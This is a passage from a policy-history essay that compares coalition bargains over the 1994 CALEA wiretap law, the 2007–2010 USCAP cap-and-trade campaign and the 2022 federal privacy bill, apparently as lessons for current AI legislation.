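The AI bargains are too recent for anyone to know whether their terms will last, but the terms of one 1994 law can be judged over three decades. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA, requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. Civil liberties groups and phone companies together blocked the proposal for two years. Then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group that had led the opposition, helped Congress write a milder version. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) refused to support it, and within three months EFF's policy staff had left to form a new organization.

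### Two years of blocking

In the early 1990s phone companies were moving to digital equipment, and the FBI feared that its agents would be unable to tap calls. In 1992 it began asking Congress to make companies design their systems for tapping. That September, a coalition of civil liberties groups, phone companies and computer companies published a report criticizing the proposal. According to the Congressional Record's *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992), companies such as IBM, Microsoft and AT&T nevertheless agreed that the FBI was "entitled to full cooperation" in using the wiretap powers it already had. The companies objected to the proposal's cost and breadth, while the civil liberties groups objected to building surveillance into the network at all.

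EFF coordinated the alliance, which grew to more than 50 organizations under the name Digital Privacy and Security Working Group. On 9 March 1994, while a new FBI draft was circulating, twenty of the group's members wrote to President Clinton. Seventeen were companies or trade associations, and the other three were the ACLU, EFF and People for the American Way. In the letter, published in EFF's newsletter (EFF 1994), the signatories said they saw no evidence that new technology was hampering the police. But they offered to work with Congress on law enforcement's "legitimate concerns", which left room for a deal.

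Two days later Jerry Berman, EFF's policy director, sent FBI director Louis Freeh the group's detailed objections. One was that the government should pay for any changes it wanted. The FBI seemed to have accepted this in principle, but it had proposed to stop paying after three years. A phone company that worried mainly about cost could already see that government payment would satisfy it.

### What the negotiators gained and gave up

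That year Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Representative Don Edwards of California, Democrats who had helped to stop earlier FBI proposals, concluded that Congress was going to pass one. They decided to write a narrower bill and asked EFF for help. When they introduced it in August, EFF (1994) praised its privacy protections but said it still opposed the concept. According to a summary by EFF (1994), two telephone trade associations took much the same position as Berman at a House hearing on 13 September. They doubted that any law was needed but called this bill a substantial improvement. Congress passed it on 7 October, and Clinton signed it on 25 October.

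The table compares the act with what the FBI had sought or with the earlier law. It draws mainly on the analysis EFF (1994) published the day after the act passed.

| Subject | Earlier FBI proposals, or existing law | The 1994 act |
|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | Every communications medium | Phone companies and other common carriers, but not internet providers, email or online services |
| Technical standards | Set by the Attorney General | Written by industry groups, with no power for the government to dictate a design |
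| Starting a tap | Police could do it remotely | An employee of the carrier has to do it |
| Encrypted messages | Carriers would have to decrypt them | Carriers decrypt only if they hold the key |
| Cost | Government pays for three years | Government pays for four years, with $500 million authorized, and later for changes that are not "reasonably achievable" |
| Records of a person's online activity | Available with a subpoena | Available only with a court order, based on "specific and articulable facts" |
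| Pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials | Could also reveal a caller's location | Carriers may not hand over location |

The act also made the FBI's requests and spending public, and it let anyone challenge the technical standards before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Berman was proudest of the provision in the table's first row, saying, "We have carved cyberspace out of this legislation."

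In return, EFF stopped resisting the central requirement. For the first time, federal law would oblige private companies to design a communications network for the convenience of the police. Some of EFF's demands were also not fully met. In August it had wanted carriers to comply only as far as the government had paid them, because the phone industry expected costs five to ten times higher than $500 million. It had also wanted an explicit right to offer services that nobody could tap, and after passage it conceded that the wording on this right still needed strengthening.

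### Reasons for bargaining and reasons for refusing

Berman's case depended on his prediction that a worse bill would pass if EFF stayed out. According to Garfinkel (1995), in *A Hackers Group Is Hacked*, Freeh had made the bill his top priority, and Berman doubted that a Democratic Congress would turn down a Democratic president's FBI director. Andrew Taubman, EFF's executive director, added that many of EFF's friends in Congress were retiring or losing their seats, so the closing session offered the best chance of winning anything for privacy.

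EPIC (1994) challenged the need for the law. It had spent two years requesting FBI records of investigations that digital technology had frustrated, and had received none. EPIC argued that police had always been able to search with a warrant but had never had a legal guarantee that a search would succeed. It warned that once Congress accepted such a guarantee for telephones, Congress could extend the guarantee to every new technology and perhaps prohibit strong encryption.

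The ACLU compared the bill to making builders install a surveillance camera in every new house, for use only with a warrant. In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee on 22 September, the ACLU (1994) calculated that $500 million over four years came to $125,000 per wiretap, since judges had authorized fewer than 1,000 in 1993. It welcomed the protection for online records but wanted Congress to pass it separately, not in exchange for wiretap access. It expected little from the internet exclusion, because online messages still traveled over phone lines that the bill would make tappable. It also called the exclusion "surely temporary" and predicted that law enforcement would "undoubtedly be back" to ask for more.

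Most of these arguments would have been sound even if Berman's forecast was right. EFF had to judge whether refusing would stop the bill or only remove the concessions from it. The evidence on this is mixed and can't settle the question. Both houses passed the bill by voice vote, and EPIC complained that there had been no floor debate, which suggests that few members were ready to fight it. But EPIC also reported that the volume of calls and faxes against the bill had astounded congressional offices. Congress did not approve the $500 million until 1996, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), so the FBI did not get everything it asked for.

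The forecast that a bill was inevitable was also partly self-fulfilling, because legislators who joined the bill for that reason made it more likely to pass. Leahy and Edwards had been two of the main obstacles to the FBI, and a bill they sponsored, improved by the best-known online rights group, was much easier to vote for than the FBI's own draft.

### The split

Nearly all civil rights groups, including the ACLU, condemned the bill, and many EFF members felt betrayed. Garfinkel (1994), in *Cyberspace confrontation*, quoted the programmer Len Tower as saying that the foundation "was supposed to be out there protecting our rights". Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, accused Berman of serving the phone companies by "getting the government to cough up half a billion dollars", and said EFF's objection to the bill had gone away once the companies' objection did.

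This suspicion had some basis. Telecommunications companies gave EFF $155,000 in 1993, about 15 percent of the $1,052,721 it received that year, and $75,000 of that came from AT&T. But the FBI had accepted the idea of government payment by March 1994, before Leahy and Edwards introduced their bill, so Berman can't have won all of that concession for his donors. The exclusion of the internet and the requirement of court orders for online records also mattered much more to EFF's members than to AT&T. The money may have made EFF more willing to negotiate, but it does not explain most of what EFF asked for.

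Accounts of Berman's departure differ. On 22 December the foundation announced that he "has left" and thanked him for his contributions (EFF, 1994). Two days earlier, *Changes in the Wind At EFF* (Meeks, 1994) had reported that the board fired Berman in October because it was unhappy with how he managed the organization. Berman called that "baloney" and suggested that he might have wanted to leave. According to Meeks, the board generally thought he had done an excellent job on the wiretap bill, but it disliked how far his Washington work had taken EFF from its grassroots beginnings. Berman told friends that the board had got cold feet about the compromise.

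Janlori Goldman, Daniel Weitzner and other policy staff left with him to found the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). Its first backers included AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Apple and Microsoft, which had together given EFF $235,000 the year before. The split fits well with Weible and Sabatier's hypothesis that leaders of groups devoted to a cause have less room to compromise than leaders of groups with a material interest. Phone companies could treat the act as a question of cost, but for EFF's members, accepting it called the organization's purpose into doubt.

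EFF's founders did not disown the deal at first. John Perry Barlow said in December 1994 that it was "far more worthy of praise than criticism", though he thought EFF had been getting too close to "the sausage factory". EFF soon moved to San Francisco and turned to lawsuits. In a May 1996 newsletter, EFF (1996) said that in 1994 and 1995 it had opposed carrying out the FBI's scheme and had helped defeat funding for it. EFF's later web page *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994* recounted the law's history without mentioning EFF's part in drafting it.

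The opposition to funding is less of a reversal than it looks. Berman had defended government payment as a way to limit surveillance, because it would force the FBI to decide what it really needed. By his reasoning, the FBI should have got no new wiretaps without funding.

By 2006 Barlow described Washington groups as "very inclined to compromise" because they want to keep their place at the table. EFF's director, Shari Steele, preferred not to lobby at all. Mike Godwin, who had worked for both EFF and CDT, thought that an uncompromising group could start a discussion for another group to finish, according to Fox News' *Electronic Frontier Foundation Would Rather Sue Than Lobby*.

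### The internet exclusion after ten years

In 1994 Freeh seemed to accept that the law covered only telephones. When Senator Larry Pressler asked him whether he wanted "strictly telephone", he replied, "That is the way I understand it." A House committee report that October named CompuServe, America Online and internet service providers among the businesses that the requirements did not cover. Both passages appear on a personal blog, Whoviating (2004).

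In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply the act to broadband and internet calls. EFF (2004) objected that Congress had "neither intended nor written" it for the internet. The act exempted "information services", but it also let the FCC treat a company as a telephone carrier if its service replaced a substantial part of local telephone service and the public interest favored doing so. The FCC reasoned that broadband had replaced dial-up connections over local phone lines. In 2005 it extended the act to broadband providers that own their lines and to internet calling services that connect with the ordinary phone network.

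Universities, companies and privacy groups sued. The briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) list Rotenberg with James Dempsey and John Morris of CDT, so the two sides of the 1994 quarrel were now defending the same exclusion. Verizon, an old ally and the successor to Bell Atlantic and GTE, changed sides and intervened in support of the FCC (D.C. Circuit 2006). A phone company that already had to comply with CALEA stood to gain if its internet rivals had to comply too.

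After the oral argument, trade press expected the challengers to win, as in RCR Wireless News' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*. On 9 June 2006 the court upheld the FCC's rules by two votes to one. Judge David Sentelle wrote that the court could not reject a reasonable reading in favor of "an alternatively plausible or an even better one", according to Fox News. In dissent, Judge Harry Edwards wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* (2006) reported that Leahy, who had sponsored the act, said the ruling went against what Congress intended.

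Sentelle was applying a doctrine under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so judges would now decide for themselves what such an exemption means, as they would with a preemption clause in a federal AI law. The change makes it harder for an agency to undo a concession, but it doesn't help a party whose exemption is vague.

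In 1994 EFF told its members that the government would pay all costs for four years, but in practice the federal fund was mainly for networks that already existed when the law passed. In 2006 the FCC ruled that carriers could not claim reimbursement for reconfiguring their networks. It also made them responsible for the cost of any equipment installed after 1 January 1995 (Congressional Research Service, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, 2009).

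### The terms that held

Other concessions lasted longer, including the 1994 rule that a carrier decrypts only what it holds the key to. The ACLU had predicted that the FBI would come back over encryption, and it did. In 2010 the FBI sought legislation to cover all online communication services and make them decrypt messages, but by EFF's account the plan was dropped after an uproar. A similar plan in 2013, with fines for companies that refused, did not reach Congress as a bill that year. Changing the rule required a new statute, which opponents could block, whereas extending the act to broadband required only a majority of FCC commissioners and a court willing to defer to them.

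The court-order rule for online records also survived, but it protected people less as phone records began to reveal more about them. Police used the same "specific and articulable facts" standard to get records of where a phone had been. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this standard was too low for location records and that police generally need a warrant to get them.

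Whether EFF was right to make the deal depends on what Congress would have done without it. If Congress would have passed the FBI's original bill, EFF kept wiretap mandates off internet providers for eleven years while the commercial internet took shape, and off email and messaging for much longer. If Congress would have passed nothing, EFF helped create a power that the FCC then enlarged. Even CDT, which Berman founded after the deal, complained in *CALEA Background* (2010) that the FBI had used the law to expand its powers against Congress's intent.

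The ACLU's warning about security has also held up. It wrote in 1994 that the bill would leave the phone system more vulnerable and that criminals might discover and exploit the mandatory access points. EFF had counted the act's requirement that carriers protect the privacy and security of customers' calls as a gain. In 2024 US officials found that China had been tapping American communications through the wiretap infrastructure for months or longer, according to doc.surf, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the law.

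## The US Climate Action Partnership, 2007 to 2010

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, spent two years agreeing in private on a plan to limit greenhouse gas emissions and then asked Congress to enact it. EFF, by contrast, joined its negotiation after key members of Congress had decided that a law was coming. Leicht would later urge the two AI camps to settle their terms quietly, much as USCAP's members had. The House passed a bill built on USCAP's plan in June 2009, but the Senate never held a final vote on such a bill, and the effort ended in July 2010.

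### The members and their plan for winning votes

Ten companies and four environmental groups launched USCAP on 22 January 2007, as Lobe (2007) reported in *Industry Hops on Climate Bandwagon*. The environmental groups included the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). The companies included Alcoa, BP America, Caterpillar, Duke Energy, DuPont and General Electric, according to NRDC's *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007). Democrats had just won control of Congress, and Lobe thought the companies had sensed the change.

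After a year of talks, USCAP's founders called for an "economy-wide, market-driven approach to climate protection" in their *Joint Statement of the United States Climate Action Partnership* (2007). They wanted a federal law that would cut emissions to as little as 70 percent of their 2007 level by 2022. More than a dozen companies joined that May, including General Motors, the first carmaker to do so, according to Environmental Defense's *U.S. Climate Action Partnership Doubles, More CEOs Call for Cap on Carbon* (2007).

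The approach came largely from Fred Krupp, EDF's president, who had argued since 1986 that environmentalists should work with business. He had helped the first President Bush and the utility executive Jim Rogers design a 1990 acid rain program that capped sulfur dioxide emissions and let power companies trade permits. The program cut emissions at a lower cost than expected. Rogers, by then head of Duke Energy, joined Krupp again in USCAP.

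USCAP's leaders also expected its companies to win Republican votes, which a bill needed because Democrats from coal and oil states reliably opposed limits on carbon, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). Earlier bills had won 43 Senate votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008. Both presidential candidates in 2008 spoke in favor of carbon limits, so the remaining votes looked within reach.

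### How free permits held the members together

USCAP published its terms in *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* in January 2009, when its members were 26 companies and five environmental groups. Each member paid $100,000 a year and had its chief executive take part in the talks, according to *Naming the Problem*, a study of the campaign by the Harvard political scientist Skocpol (2013).

Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, each good for one ton. A company hands in a permit for every ton it emits and can buy permits from companies with extras. Suppose a utility emits 10 million tons a year and permits cost $10, the starting minimum auction price that USCAP suggested. If the utility has to buy all its permits, it pays $100 million. If the government gives it 8 million free, it pays $20 million. In both cases it saves $10 for every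 ton it cuts, and total emissions are the same because the number of permits is the same.

Free permits were well suited to serve as a side payment, a benefit that compensates a member for what the common plan would cost it. The members estimated that permits would be worth trillions of dollars over the life of the program. Companies could receive much of that value without any weakening of the cap, the environmental groups' top priority. The cost would have fallen largely on the Treasury, which could otherwise have sold the permits. President Obama's first budget had counted on cap-and-trade as a major source of revenue.

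| Who | What the blueprint offered or required |
|---|---|
| Environmental groups | Emissions down to 80 to 86 percent of the 2005 level by 2020 and to 20 percent by 2050 |
| Local electricity and gas utilities | A large share of permit value, "e.g., 40%", to hold down customers' bills |
| Manufacturers with foreign competitors | Free permits to cover their added costs until the competitive imbalance shrank |
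| Power generators that could not pass on their costs | Free permits until low-carbon technology was practicable |
| Coal-burning companies | Cash for each ton of carbon dioxide they captured and buried, about $90 at the first projects |
| Oil refiners | A duty to hold permits for the fuel their customers burned, and help for those customers with no share specified |
| All companies under the cap | Offsets, initially up to 2 billion tons a year |

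Unlike free permits, offsets let companies emit more than the cap allowed if they paid for reductions elsewhere, such as by protecting tropical forests. If those reductions were not real, total emissions would rise. The members admitted that their targets depended on the offsets, and that with fewer offsets the targets would have to be weaker to keep costs the same. Some environmentalists thought this conceded too much. *USCAP Blueprint Chorus Sings Complex Tune to Half-Empty Caucus Room* (Handley, 2009) collected early criticism, including a post in which Joseph Romm of the Center for American Progress called the plan "weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy".

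The members left some questions open. They set the 2020 target as a range because they had agreed that each would lobby for its preferred number within it. They gave a figure for only one share of the permits, and only as an example. They wanted federal and state programs to be compatible but did not say whether a state could keep a stricter cap.

The members also made parts of the deal depend on other parts. All of them would support emission limits for new coal plants only if Congress also enacted the cash payments for carbon capture. But they acknowledged that Congress would write the law, and legislators could keep one half of a trade and drop the other, or give the same permits to someone else.

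### From the blueprint to the House vote

Democrats Henry Waxman of California and Ed Markey of Massachusetts based their American Clean Energy and Security Act on USCAP's blueprint, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). The March 2009 House draft included the economy-wide targets and national emissions registry that USCAP had recommended (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009).

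The bargaining over permits then started again with more people involved. USCAP had divided the benefits among its members, but Waxman and Markey needed a majority of the House, including Democrats from states that mined coal or burned it for electricity, who bargained hard. In June 2009 the House passed the bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. It would have failed if those eight Republicans had voted no. The White House helped round up the last votes, and an aide to Markey said the bill would not have passed without that help.

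USCAP had therefore produced a bill that could pass one chamber, whereas the AI bills of 2026 have not yet passed either. But the concessions that won over coal-state Democrats were expensive for some of USCAP's own members.

### Why four members left

The National Wildlife Federation left before the House began its work. Skocpol dates its departure to early 2009 and gives no reason. The January blueprint doesn't list it as a member, so it may have been unwilling to endorse the detailed terms. Other environmentalists objected most to the offsets and the help for coal, and either could have been the reason it left.

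On 16 February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar announced that they would not renew their memberships. ConocoPhillips gave the clearest reason. Its chief executive, Jim Mulva, objected that the House bill and the Senate proposals had disadvantaged the transportation sector and left American refineries "unfairly penalized versus international competition". According to press reports republished by Climateer Investing (2010), a major factor for Mulva was the American Petroleum Institute's calculation that refiners would ultimately be held responsible for 44 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions.

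ConocoPhillips had accepted the refiners' duty a year earlier, when it signed the blueprint. The members had described the duty as an accounting function, since refiners would pass the cost on to drivers. They had also agreed that the effect on drivers should be "generally proportionate" to the effect on electricity customers. But they had suggested a share of the permits for electricity and gas customers and none for drivers, so refiners had little to cite when Congress divided the permits. The company's statement, ConocoPhillips (2010), lists "fair and equitable treatment of the transportation sector" among its aims in leaving. The division of permit value between electricity and fuel therefore drove the company out.

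BP shared the worry about refining, as Mufson (2010) reported in *ConocoPhillips, BP and Caterpillar Quit USCAP*, but stressed natural gas. Its spokesman, Ronnie Chappell, said that concessions to the coal industry, meant to win legislators' support, would keep demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years, according to AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010). Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal, so a gas producer would normally expect to gain from a carbon price, but the concessions took that gain away by helping coal plants stay open.

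In the blueprint, the members had justified the payments for carbon capture partly as a way to stop gas prices rising too fast as utilities switched away from coal, which suited companies that bought gas. By February 2010 gas had become more abundant, according to Mufson, and producers had more to sell. BP's alternatives to a deal had improved while the terms on offer had got worse. A company spokesperson, quoted in *Oil majors go solo with emissions campaign*, linked BP's decision to leave to the legislation becoming "more focused on specific details".

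Caterpillar's reason for leaving is the hardest to identify. IndustryWeek's *Caterpillar, ConocoPhillips, BP America Leave Climate Coalition* (2010) attributes the complaint about natural gas to all three companies. But Caterpillar sells machines to coal mines, so a bill that favored coal over gas should have troubled it less than it troubled BP.

The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group that opposed the bill, gave a harsher explanation. In *President Obama's Cap-and-Trade Policy Takes Another Hit* (2010), it argued that the three companies had realized USCAP was a front for General Electric, the utilities and their environmental allies. That description ignores the terms that oil companies had helped to negotiate, but ConocoPhillips and BP were both complaining that the benefits had gone to others.

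The exits reduced USCAP to 28 members. Shell was the only oil company left, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP, ConocoPhillips drop out of Climate Action Program* (2010). Inside Climate News suggested that a smaller group might be free to take stronger positions. The smaller group could also have been more coherent, but the environmental groups valued the companies mainly for their supposed influence over Republicans, and oil companies had more of that influence than most.

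### The end in the Senate

In January 2010, a month before the exits, the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts and took away the Democrats' sixtieth Senate vote. Negotiators kept seeking a bipartisan deal by offering more side payments, including some for senators from oil states. The explosion of a BP rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April made those concessions harder to include.

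The negotiators also proposed removing the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. This especially angered Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club, because it traded an existing power for a new program they considered weak. Safety groups had a similar complaint about the House AI drafts, which would have replaced state rules with federal ones.

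Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, whom many had considered a moderate, pulled out, citing a dispute over immigration. John McCain, who had cosponsored the 2003 and 2005 bills, no longer supported cap-and-trade. In July Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, gave up because no version of the bill could come near 60 votes. In the end, no Republican senator supported any form of cap-and-trade.

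### Skocpol's explanation

Skocpol argues that USCAP was a bargain among insiders that lacked organized public support and relied on a kind of Republican party that no longer existed. She also sees the bargain as lopsided. A company could negotiate favorable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the result. EDF and NRDC could not do the same, because pushing publicly for tougher terms would have broken the agreement they needed. They therefore repeatedly gave ground on free permits and offsets. The departures of BP and ConocoPhillips in 2010 support her view. Both companies had little to lose by leaving after they had helped shape the bill, while Krupp had built his career on such agreements.

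She tests how much public organization matters by comparing the climate campaign with the health reform that Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), an alliance of unions, consumer groups and community groups, had about $47 million and used it to build local networks across the country. When Brown's election nearly stopped the health bill, HCAN gave up its favorite provision, a public insurance plan, and pressed House Democrats to pass the bill.

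The climate campaign had more money but spent much of it on advertising. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year. Clean Energy Works, which began only after the House vote, spent about $50 million on advertisements promising "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Opponents had a much more concrete message, telling families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24 percent of people said they understood what cap-and-trade meant.

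Her evidence on the Republicans is the strongest part of her case. She uses scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress by how often they take the environmental side. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. McCain's scores had fallen below those of his party's leaders by 2007, two years before USCAP's leaders took their plan to Congress expecting his help. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that emerged in early 2009, then made compromise dangerous for Republicans who might still have considered it.

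### The recession, the White House and the Senate's rules

Many people who worked on the bill believe the recession made it impossible to pass. Skocpol answers that the House passed it during the recession and that health reform became law in the same economy. The Senate had also rejected weaker versions in 2003 and 2005, when the economy was growing. She cites the sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, who found that economic conditions had only a modest effect on public concern about climate change and that what politicians said mattered more. Concern had begun to fall in 2007, before the recession. The downturn probably made the claim about family costs more effective, but it does not explain why the Senate lacked the votes in better years.

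Others blamed President Obama for putting health reform first, as Dan Lashof of NRDC did within days of Reid's announcement. Skocpol replies that Obama was gathering House votes for the climate bill months before he did so for health reform, and that his staff were willing to help once a majority was close. When climate advocates asked for more, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans". The health debate took up the Senate's time while the climate bill waited, so the delay may have hurt the bill's chances. But an earlier vote would still have needed Republican senators, and McCain, the most likely to support the bill, had already backed away.

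The Senate's 60-vote rule is a better explanation, and Skocpol accepts much of it. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* argues that without the rule, or with a recession at a different time, the bill would have passed and everyone would now be praising USCAP's strategy. In the House, 44 of the 255 Democrats who voted opposed the bill, about one in six. If Senate Democrats had split the same way, about 49 of the 59 who remained after Brown's victory would have voted yes. Ten Democrats had opposed the 2003 bill, which also suggests about 49 votes. Without the 60-vote rule, 50 votes and the vice president's tiebreaker would have passed the bill, so one Republican could have been enough. This estimate is crude, but it makes Grist's claim plausible.

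The record therefore supports Skocpol on the Republican shift, and the 60-vote rule turned a narrow shortage of votes into a hopeless one. It gives less support to the idea that a campaign like HCAN's could have saved the bill. The health bill passed the Senate in December 2009 with the votes of all 60 members of the Democratic caucus and no Republicans, so HCAN only had to help keep one party together. Climate advocates never expected to keep the votes of coal-state Democrats. Liberal groups in those states would have struggled to persuade these senators that higher coal costs were good for their voters, and would have had even less influence over Republicans.

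USCAP's side payments did not work on Republican senators for a similar reason. Free permits could compensate a utility for its costs, but USCAP's companies could not protect a senator from his own party's primary voters. McCain faced a primary challenge in 2010 from J.D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host. Mike Castle, a Delaware congressman who had supported cap-and-trade, lost that year's Republican Senate primary to a candidate backed by the Tea Party.

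## The federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Republican opposition to carbon limits left USCAP's bill without enough votes, but both parties said they wanted a federal privacy law. Companies wanted a single national rule to replace differing state ones, and privacy groups wanted rights for people in the many states that had no privacy law. In 2022 and again in 2024, senior Democrats and Republicans in Congress wrote a bill together, but the full House voted on neither. Supporters of a privacy law disagreed on two terms that any bill had to settle.

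### Who may sue, and whose law applies

One of the disputed terms was preemption. Companies wanted a federal ceiling, while many state officials and privacy advocates wanted a floor.

The other was the private right of action, which lets people sue a company for violating their rights under a law. If a law lacks this right, a woman whose health app sells her records without her permission can only complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or her state's attorney general, and hope that officials have time for her case. Companies fear that lawyers will gather thousands of customers into lawsuits over minor violations.

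There is evidence for both views. Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, considers enforcement perhaps the most essential part of any privacy bill. But one of his examples of strong enforcement is Texas, where a motivated attorney general with a large budget has made good use of a fairly weak law. States that spend less could not easily do the same. Private suits can also become too numerous. In August 2026 California's legislature voted unanimously to stop individuals from suing over one kind of website tracking, after such claims had flooded the federal courts, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). New Jersey, by contrast, expanded private suits that summer by letting injured minors sue online services for $5,000 per violation.

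Members of Congress had proposed several combinations of the two terms by 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152*, 2022).

| Bill | Main sponsors | State privacy laws | Suits by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act | Senator Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Overrides only weaker ones | Yes |
| Data Care Act | Senator Brian Schatz, Democrat | Leaves them in place | Not mentioned |
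| Control Our Data Act (draft) | House Republicans | Overrides them | No |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Representatives Frank Pallone, Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, Republican | Overrides them, with exceptions | Yes, after two years |

Pallone and McMorris Rodgers took roughly the Republican position on state laws and the Democratic position on lawsuits, then softened both.

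### The compromise of 2022

Pallone, who chaired the House committee, and McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, released their draft on 2 June 2022 with Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Hunton's *House Subcommittee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022) calls it the "Three Corners" draft because it had the support of three of the two committees' four leaders. The fourth, Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, did not back it.

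The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) would have let companies use personal data only as needed to provide a service or for one of 17 permitted purposes. People could have seen, corrected and deleted their data. The bill would also have prohibited most companies from using data in ways that discriminated by race, sex or other protected characteristics, and required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms for harm.

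The 2022 bill would have overridden state laws "covered by the provisions" of the federal one, but it exempted sixteen categories, including general consumer protection laws and laws on reporting data breaches. It also exempted a few statutes by name, such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and other biometric data, and preserved Californians' right to sue after a data breach. Each exception gave supporters of an existing state law less reason to oppose the bill.

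Individuals could have sued for damages in federal court, starting two years after enactment. They would first have had to notify the FTC or their state attorney general and, if they were suing a small or medium-size business, give it a chance to fix the problem. These conditions reassured companies but made the right to sue less useful to individuals.

The committee made the bill more attractive to Democrats before voting. It cut the wait for private suits from four years to two and let the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, enforce the federal one too, according to National Law Review's *House Committee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022). On 20 July the committee approved the bill 53 to 2. No comprehensive privacy bill had previously been ready for a floor vote in either chamber, IAPP's *American Data Privacy and Protection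 Act heads for US House floor* reported. Lori Trahan, who would later put a similar preemption clause into the House AI bills, celebrated on Twitter.

The two opponents were Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, both California Democrats (Hendrix, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*, 2022). The lopsided vote exaggerated the bill's support. Some members voted to advance it but warned that they would oppose it on the House floor without further changes (Mondaq, *Proposed Federal Data Protection Law Amended and Advanced*, 2022).

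### The objections of California and Cantwell

California had enacted a comprehensive privacy law in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020. The day before the committee vote, the speaker of the state Assembly wrote to Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a San Francisco Democrat. In the letter, published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), he warned that Congress would be replacing the state's law with a "watered-down version". He also feared that the federal law would jeopardize bills California was considering on children's online services, cameras in cars and software that supervises exams.

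Others in the state agreed. California's attorney general and nine colleagues from other states asked Congress to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022) reminded Pelosi that almost 9.4 million people had voted for the 2020 measure and called the federal bill a "Trojan horse". The ACLU of Northern California complained that the bill would dismantle more than 50 years of work in the state, in a post quoted in *ADPPA Advances. But what about the elephant* (The Nexus of Privacy, 2022).

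On 1 September Pelosi praised the committee and welcomed the new right to seek damages in court. But she said it was "imperative that California continues offering and enforcing the nation's strongest privacy rights", according to Orrick's *Pelosi cites preemption concerns in federal privacy bill* (2022). The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her statement a "potential death knell". She did not reject the bill outright and promised to work with Pallone on California's concerns. But as Speaker she largely controlled which bills the House voted on, and she never scheduled a vote on this one. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

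But a week before her statement, national privacy groups had joined civil rights and consumer organizations, 48 in all, in urging her to hold a vote (EPIC 2022). They feared that failure would "forestall progress on this issue for years to come", and they have been right so far. EPIC had refused to bargain over the 1994 wiretap law, but that law created a new surveillance power, while the privacy bill would have given most Americans rights they did not have.

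Experts disagreed along similar lines. Daniel Castro, in ITIF's *No State Should Stand in the Way of Privacy Protections* (2022), called the bill "far from perfect" but thought it was an important compromise. The law professor Danielle Citron, in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation*, saw great promise in the bill but defended Pelosi because California would no longer be able to pass stronger laws.

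Cantwell said the bill had "major enforcement holes", and she wanted a stronger right to sue. She and Schatz also wanted a broad "duty of loyalty", meaning a general ban on using people's data in ways that hurt them. The ADPPA used the same phrase for a narrower list of prohibited practices. As chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell could keep the bill from moving in the Senate. A House vote might have achieved little in 2022, so Pelosi's decision was not the only reason the bill failed.

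### Why one strong state law was enough

Suppose one state has a minimum wage of $16 an hour and most other states have none. Congress proposes a national minimum of $15 that no state may exceed. Workers in most states would gain, but the lowest-paid workers in the first state could face a pay cut. If Congress raised the figure to $17, those workers would get a raise, but their state could not later raise its minimum to $18.

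California was in the position of the $16 state. When the ADPPA left committee, only five states had comprehensive privacy laws. People in the other 45 would have no such law if the bill failed, so even a mediocre federal bill was a gain for them. Californians would still have a good law, so they could reasonably refuse terms that were a great improvement for almost everyone else.

Some of those terms were better than California's own. The state let individuals sue over data breaches, while the ADPPA would have let them sue over many other violations. But California's officials also wanted to keep the power to write new, stronger rules, which no improvement in the bill's protections could fully replace. Giving the California Privacy Protection Agency a part in federal enforcement did not win it over. After Pelosi's statement, its director, Ashkan Soltani, asked for "a true floor", according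 to the agency.

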